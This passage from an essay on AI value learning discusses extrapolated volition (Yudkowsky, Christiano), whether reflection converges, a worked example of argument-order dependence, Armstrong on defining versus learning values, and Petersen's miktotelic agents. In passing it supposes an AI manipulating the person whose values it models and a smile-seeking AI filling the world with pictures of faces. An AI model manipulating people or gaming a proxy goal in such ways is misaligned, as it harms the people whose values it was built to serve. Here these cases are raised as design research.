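The AI eradicates malaria without knowing much else about U. Some conclusions are easy to forecast even when a person would have to learn a great deal to reach them. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and points out that Fred still wouldn't want anyone to build one that filled the solar system with paperclips. A forecast can also cover a whole population, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing about something.

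This is Dewey's rule, with the possible results of the deliberation as the candidate functions. But the designer no longer chooses a separate evidence rule, because the description makes the target a matter of fact, and anything that helps predict the deliberation is evidence about the target. If the model records the person as she was before the AI started, the AI also can't change the target by manipulating her.

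All this assumes the AI can reason well about such an abstract definition. An AI might become powerful long before it could predict what someone would think after three centuries in surroundings no human has ever lived in.

### Where the comparison with π fails

Two procedures for reflection can give different results even when both run exactly as their designers intended. Calculating π is different, because mathematicians have proved that their many formulas for it give the same number. If two calculations of a digit disagree, at least one contains a mistake.

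The designer has to choose whose brain to model and as of which day, how long that person will think, and what they will read. Christiano and Yudkowsky choose differently, and neither has made an error in calculation. Christiano's definition uses one person. Yudkowsky thinks we shouldn't extrapolate the person someone would become by deciding everything alone in a padded cell, because people normally form their values with others.

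A precise definition can also be useless. Yudkowsky imagines a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads Fred's volition from how its leaves wave. We could specify this procedure as exactly as the one involving centuries of thought, and call it extrapolation too. We would reject it because we already have some idea of what an extrapolation should be like.

We can test a method for guessing digits of π by computing the digits. Nobody has spent centuries in ideal reflection, so an AI forecasting what people would conclude from it would have to rely on shorter cases to test its forecasts, such as how people change their minds after a year of study.

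### Does reflection converge?

*What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an online post, separates two claims about convergence. The weaker claim is that each person's values would approach some function if she had suitable time and resources to reflect. The stronger claim is that everyone's values would approach about the same function. Christiano's definition requires at most the weaker claim because it uses only one person, and it could avoid requiring convergence at all by stopping the reflection at a fixed time. Yudkowsky's definition requires enough agreement among people for the AI to have something to act on.

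Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect agreement. People often disagree because they hold different factual beliefs or haven't thought a problem through, and some of their conflicts come from impulses they would rather not have. He also says that hatreds, such as those two peoples have for each other, tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

A commenter on the post argued that values people endorse on reflection should be consistent, citing the representation theorems and money pumps. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that a person's reflection would always lead to the same values. The axioms require her preferences to fit some utility function, but a great many functions meet that requirement, and which one she reaches could depend on how she reflects.

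The consistency of a preference can also be a poor guide to how much it matters. Another participant loves his children and likes chocolate, but at any given moment he is more likely to be fed up with his children than with chocolate. He wants an AI to respect his love for his children, which is the greater but less consistent preference. If he misses them when they are away and wants peace when they are home, his love is muddled in Yudkowsky's sense, and a procedure that discounts muddle could give it too little weight.

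The order in which someone hears arguments can affect what they conclude. For example, Maria is deciding whether to leave her money for a hospital, a forest reserve or a statue of herself. According to one argument, only the experiences of living beings matter. According to another, wild places are valuable in themselves, whether or not anyone experiences anything there. Maria would accept whichever argument she heard first, but she rejects any argument that conflicts with one she has already accepted.

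| Legacy | Utility if she hears the argument about experience first | Utility if she hears the argument about wild places first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Forest | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Statue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving her more time doesn't help. If she hears the arguments again, she rejects the second one for the same reason as before. Both sets of utilities are stable and fit the axioms. We could tell her to consider both arguments together with an open mind, but that would be a third procedure, which might give yet another result.

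The designer could average the results, which favours the hospital by 8 to 7. But if we double the utilities in the second column, which doesn't change the preferences they represent, the forest wins by 12 to 11. The average also depends on how we count arguments. If we split the argument about wild places into two versions that support each other, four of the six possible orders begin with one of them, so the forest wins by 8 to about 7.3.

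Another option is to keep only what the results share. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes a similar approach for the whole species. He would have the AI overlay the reflective equilibria people might reach and act on whatever has the most coherent support among them. Someone is in reflective equilibrium when her principles fit her judgments about particular cases, after she has revised each in light of the other. For Maria, keeping only what the results share rules out the statue but doesn't rank the hospital and the forest, so no single utility function represents the result. The AI could keep both possibilities open until she decides. In the worst case, the results share nothing. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be nothing humanity wants in this sense, and he thinks the AI should then stop instead of forcing an answer.

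Or the designer could choose one order and defend it. Asking Maria doesn't settle which order to choose. She may have no opinion beforehand, and afterwards she will approve of whichever order she went through, because the other would have led her to accept an argument she now rejects.

Yudkowsky discusses a similar problem about wisdom. We can ask how someone would define wisdom if she knew more, then ask the version of her who is wiser by that definition, and repeat until the answer stops changing. We can't start by asking how she would define it if she were wiser, because that question already uses the definition. Yudkowsky admits that different starting points may lead to different stable answers, and he would accept any of them that makes a good place to live.

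He also wants to limit how freely designers can pick a procedure. He accepts their looking for one that gives a coherent answer, if they try only a few. If the programmers want no part in the result, he suggests allowing them about three attempts in all, which gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Someone who searched through sixteen procedures for a result she liked would be choosing the result herself.

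### Learning values or defining them

If both of Maria's rankings survive reflection, there may be no further fact about which one is hers. Armstrong argues for a general version of this view in *Learning values, or defining them?* He compares two questions that may never be settled: whether there is a teapot between the orbits of Earth and Mars, and who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal.

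The teapot is either there or not, even if we never find out. But we already know everything relevant about the match. Argentina won by the official result, but the goal was against the rules, so whether Argentina won depends on what we mean by winning.

Researchers often write that a person has a true reward function R and that their procedure P estimates it. Armstrong thinks that most of them have actually proposed P as a definition of that person's values. When P gives a strange result, researchers who believe in R will try to make P a better estimator, for example by making it more rational, while those who see P as a definition will ask whether it is a good one. Armstrong says he found some of the problems with value learning only because he treated R as non-existent.

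In his own 2019 research agenda, he proposes constructing a utility function from a person's partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison she makes in her mind between two situations that differ in some limited way, with everything else left vague. The procedure would identify these comparisons, put them on a common scale, weight them and combine them. It would also use her preferences about her own preferences to resolve conflicts.

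Suppose Maria's wish to help the sick adds 4 to the hospital's score, her love of wild places adds 3 to the forest's, and her wish for admiration adds 5 to the statue's, so the statue scores highest. But she also wishes she cared less about admiration. If that wish cuts the weight of admiration by 80%, the statue falls to 1 and the hospital scores highest. If it cuts the weight by only 10%, the statue still scores highest, with 4.5. The designer may be unable to determine from any observation of Maria which weight is right. Armstrong aimed for an adequate function, so this is less of a problem for him than for someone looking for R.

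Partial preferences also have to cover situations the person has never considered. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) covers his later work on extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, for example deciding what "mass" means once we learn about special relativity, or whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. Maria might similarly have to extend her concept of a wild place if someone offered her a forest of genetically engineered trees. The episode also discusses whether there is only one right way to extend a concept.

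Moral realists, who think some things are good regardless of what anyone concludes about them, can reply that Armstrong needs a further standard too. If a procedure defined Maria's values, its result would be right by definition, and nobody could call the procedure mistaken. But we think reading Fred's values from a potted plant would be a mistake. To judge a definition, we need some idea of what it should capture, and the realist says it should capture R.

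In the football example, we can criticise a rule for deciding matches because it rewards cheating, without supposing a hidden fact about who really won. Armstrong likewise asks whether a definition is acceptable for its purpose. But the purpose of defining human values is to direct an AI towards what matters, so we can't judge a definition without some view about what matters. That view could be based on other things people care about. The realist is right that criticism requires a further standard, but this doesn't show that the standard is independent of people.

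Armstrong adds that belief in R is misleading even if the realists are right, because it is very hard to make a procedure converge on something nobody has satisfactorily defined. This seems too pessimistic, since people improved thermometers long before they could define temperature, partly by checking whether different kinds agreed. If many different procedures for reflection led to nearly the same function, that would be some evidence that they were tracking something real, although shared human psychology could also explain it. Cases like Maria's would support Armstrong if they were common.

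### Petersen's question

A machine that learns values needs the same kind of standard. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) asks how any system could learn a final value, something it pursues for its own sake. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen, but only as a means of winning, so it will sacrifice the queen to win.

He argues that final values can't be learned. On his account, learning requires feedback about how far the system is from where it should be, so a random change, such as one caused by a cosmic ray, isn't learning even if it happens to be an improvement. If a system uses such feedback to correct a value, it is applying a further standard, and that standard is its real final value. Dewey's agent seems to fit this description, since it changes the weights of its candidate functions but keeps the criterion by which it judges them.

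Petersen answers that a final value can start out abstract, and the system can learn what it amounts to. Dickens's Scrooge hoards money and later spreads good cheer. We could say that he acquired a new final value, or that he always wanted to be happy and found out what happiness involved. Petersen accepts either one as learning. An AI told to maximise the values described in a sealed envelope would learn in the same sense, and so would one that had to predict Christiano's deliberation.

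Unlike the envelope, an abstract goal such as "happiness" may not contain an answer. Petersen proposes that the system make such a goal more specific by looking for coherence, which means adjusting its beliefs, goals and judgments about cases until they fit together as well as possible. Any of these can be revised. He compares this to seating guests at a wedding, where each pair gets along well or badly and the planner looks for the arrangement with the best total.

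He illustrates the difficulty with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. Petersen imagines these scores:

| University | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Harvard wins by 67 to 61 with weights of 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 with weights of 3, 3 and 4. Petersen argues that Raiffa worried about the weights because some combinations really would have been better for him, and that this suggests a more complex value, such as happiness, behind the three scores.

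Petersen suggests giving an AI many simple goals of this kind and letting it work out what they have in common. An AI whose only goal was to see smiles might fill the world with tiny pictures of smiling faces. If it also had to take account of laughter, reports of happiness, brain scans and freedom from coercion, it might conclude that they all usually have the same underlying cause, and pursue that. He calls such agents miktotelic, from the Greek for "blended goal".

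This approach still needs a prior standard, as Petersen acknowledges. Coherence itself becomes the fixed final goal, and the designers supply the simple goals that the system has to fit together. But coherence may not select a single result. Each of Maria's rankings fits the argument she accepted, so a system that looked only for coherence could settle on either one. A system can also make its goals fit the facts by lowering its goals, which Petersen calls "thinkful wishing". For example, someone who can't reach some grapes might decide that they were probably sour.

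The most obvious serious challenge he sees for his proposal is finding the right mixture of simple goals. Designers would normally find it by trial and error, but he expects that with a superintelligent system they would probably have no chance to try again after the first error.
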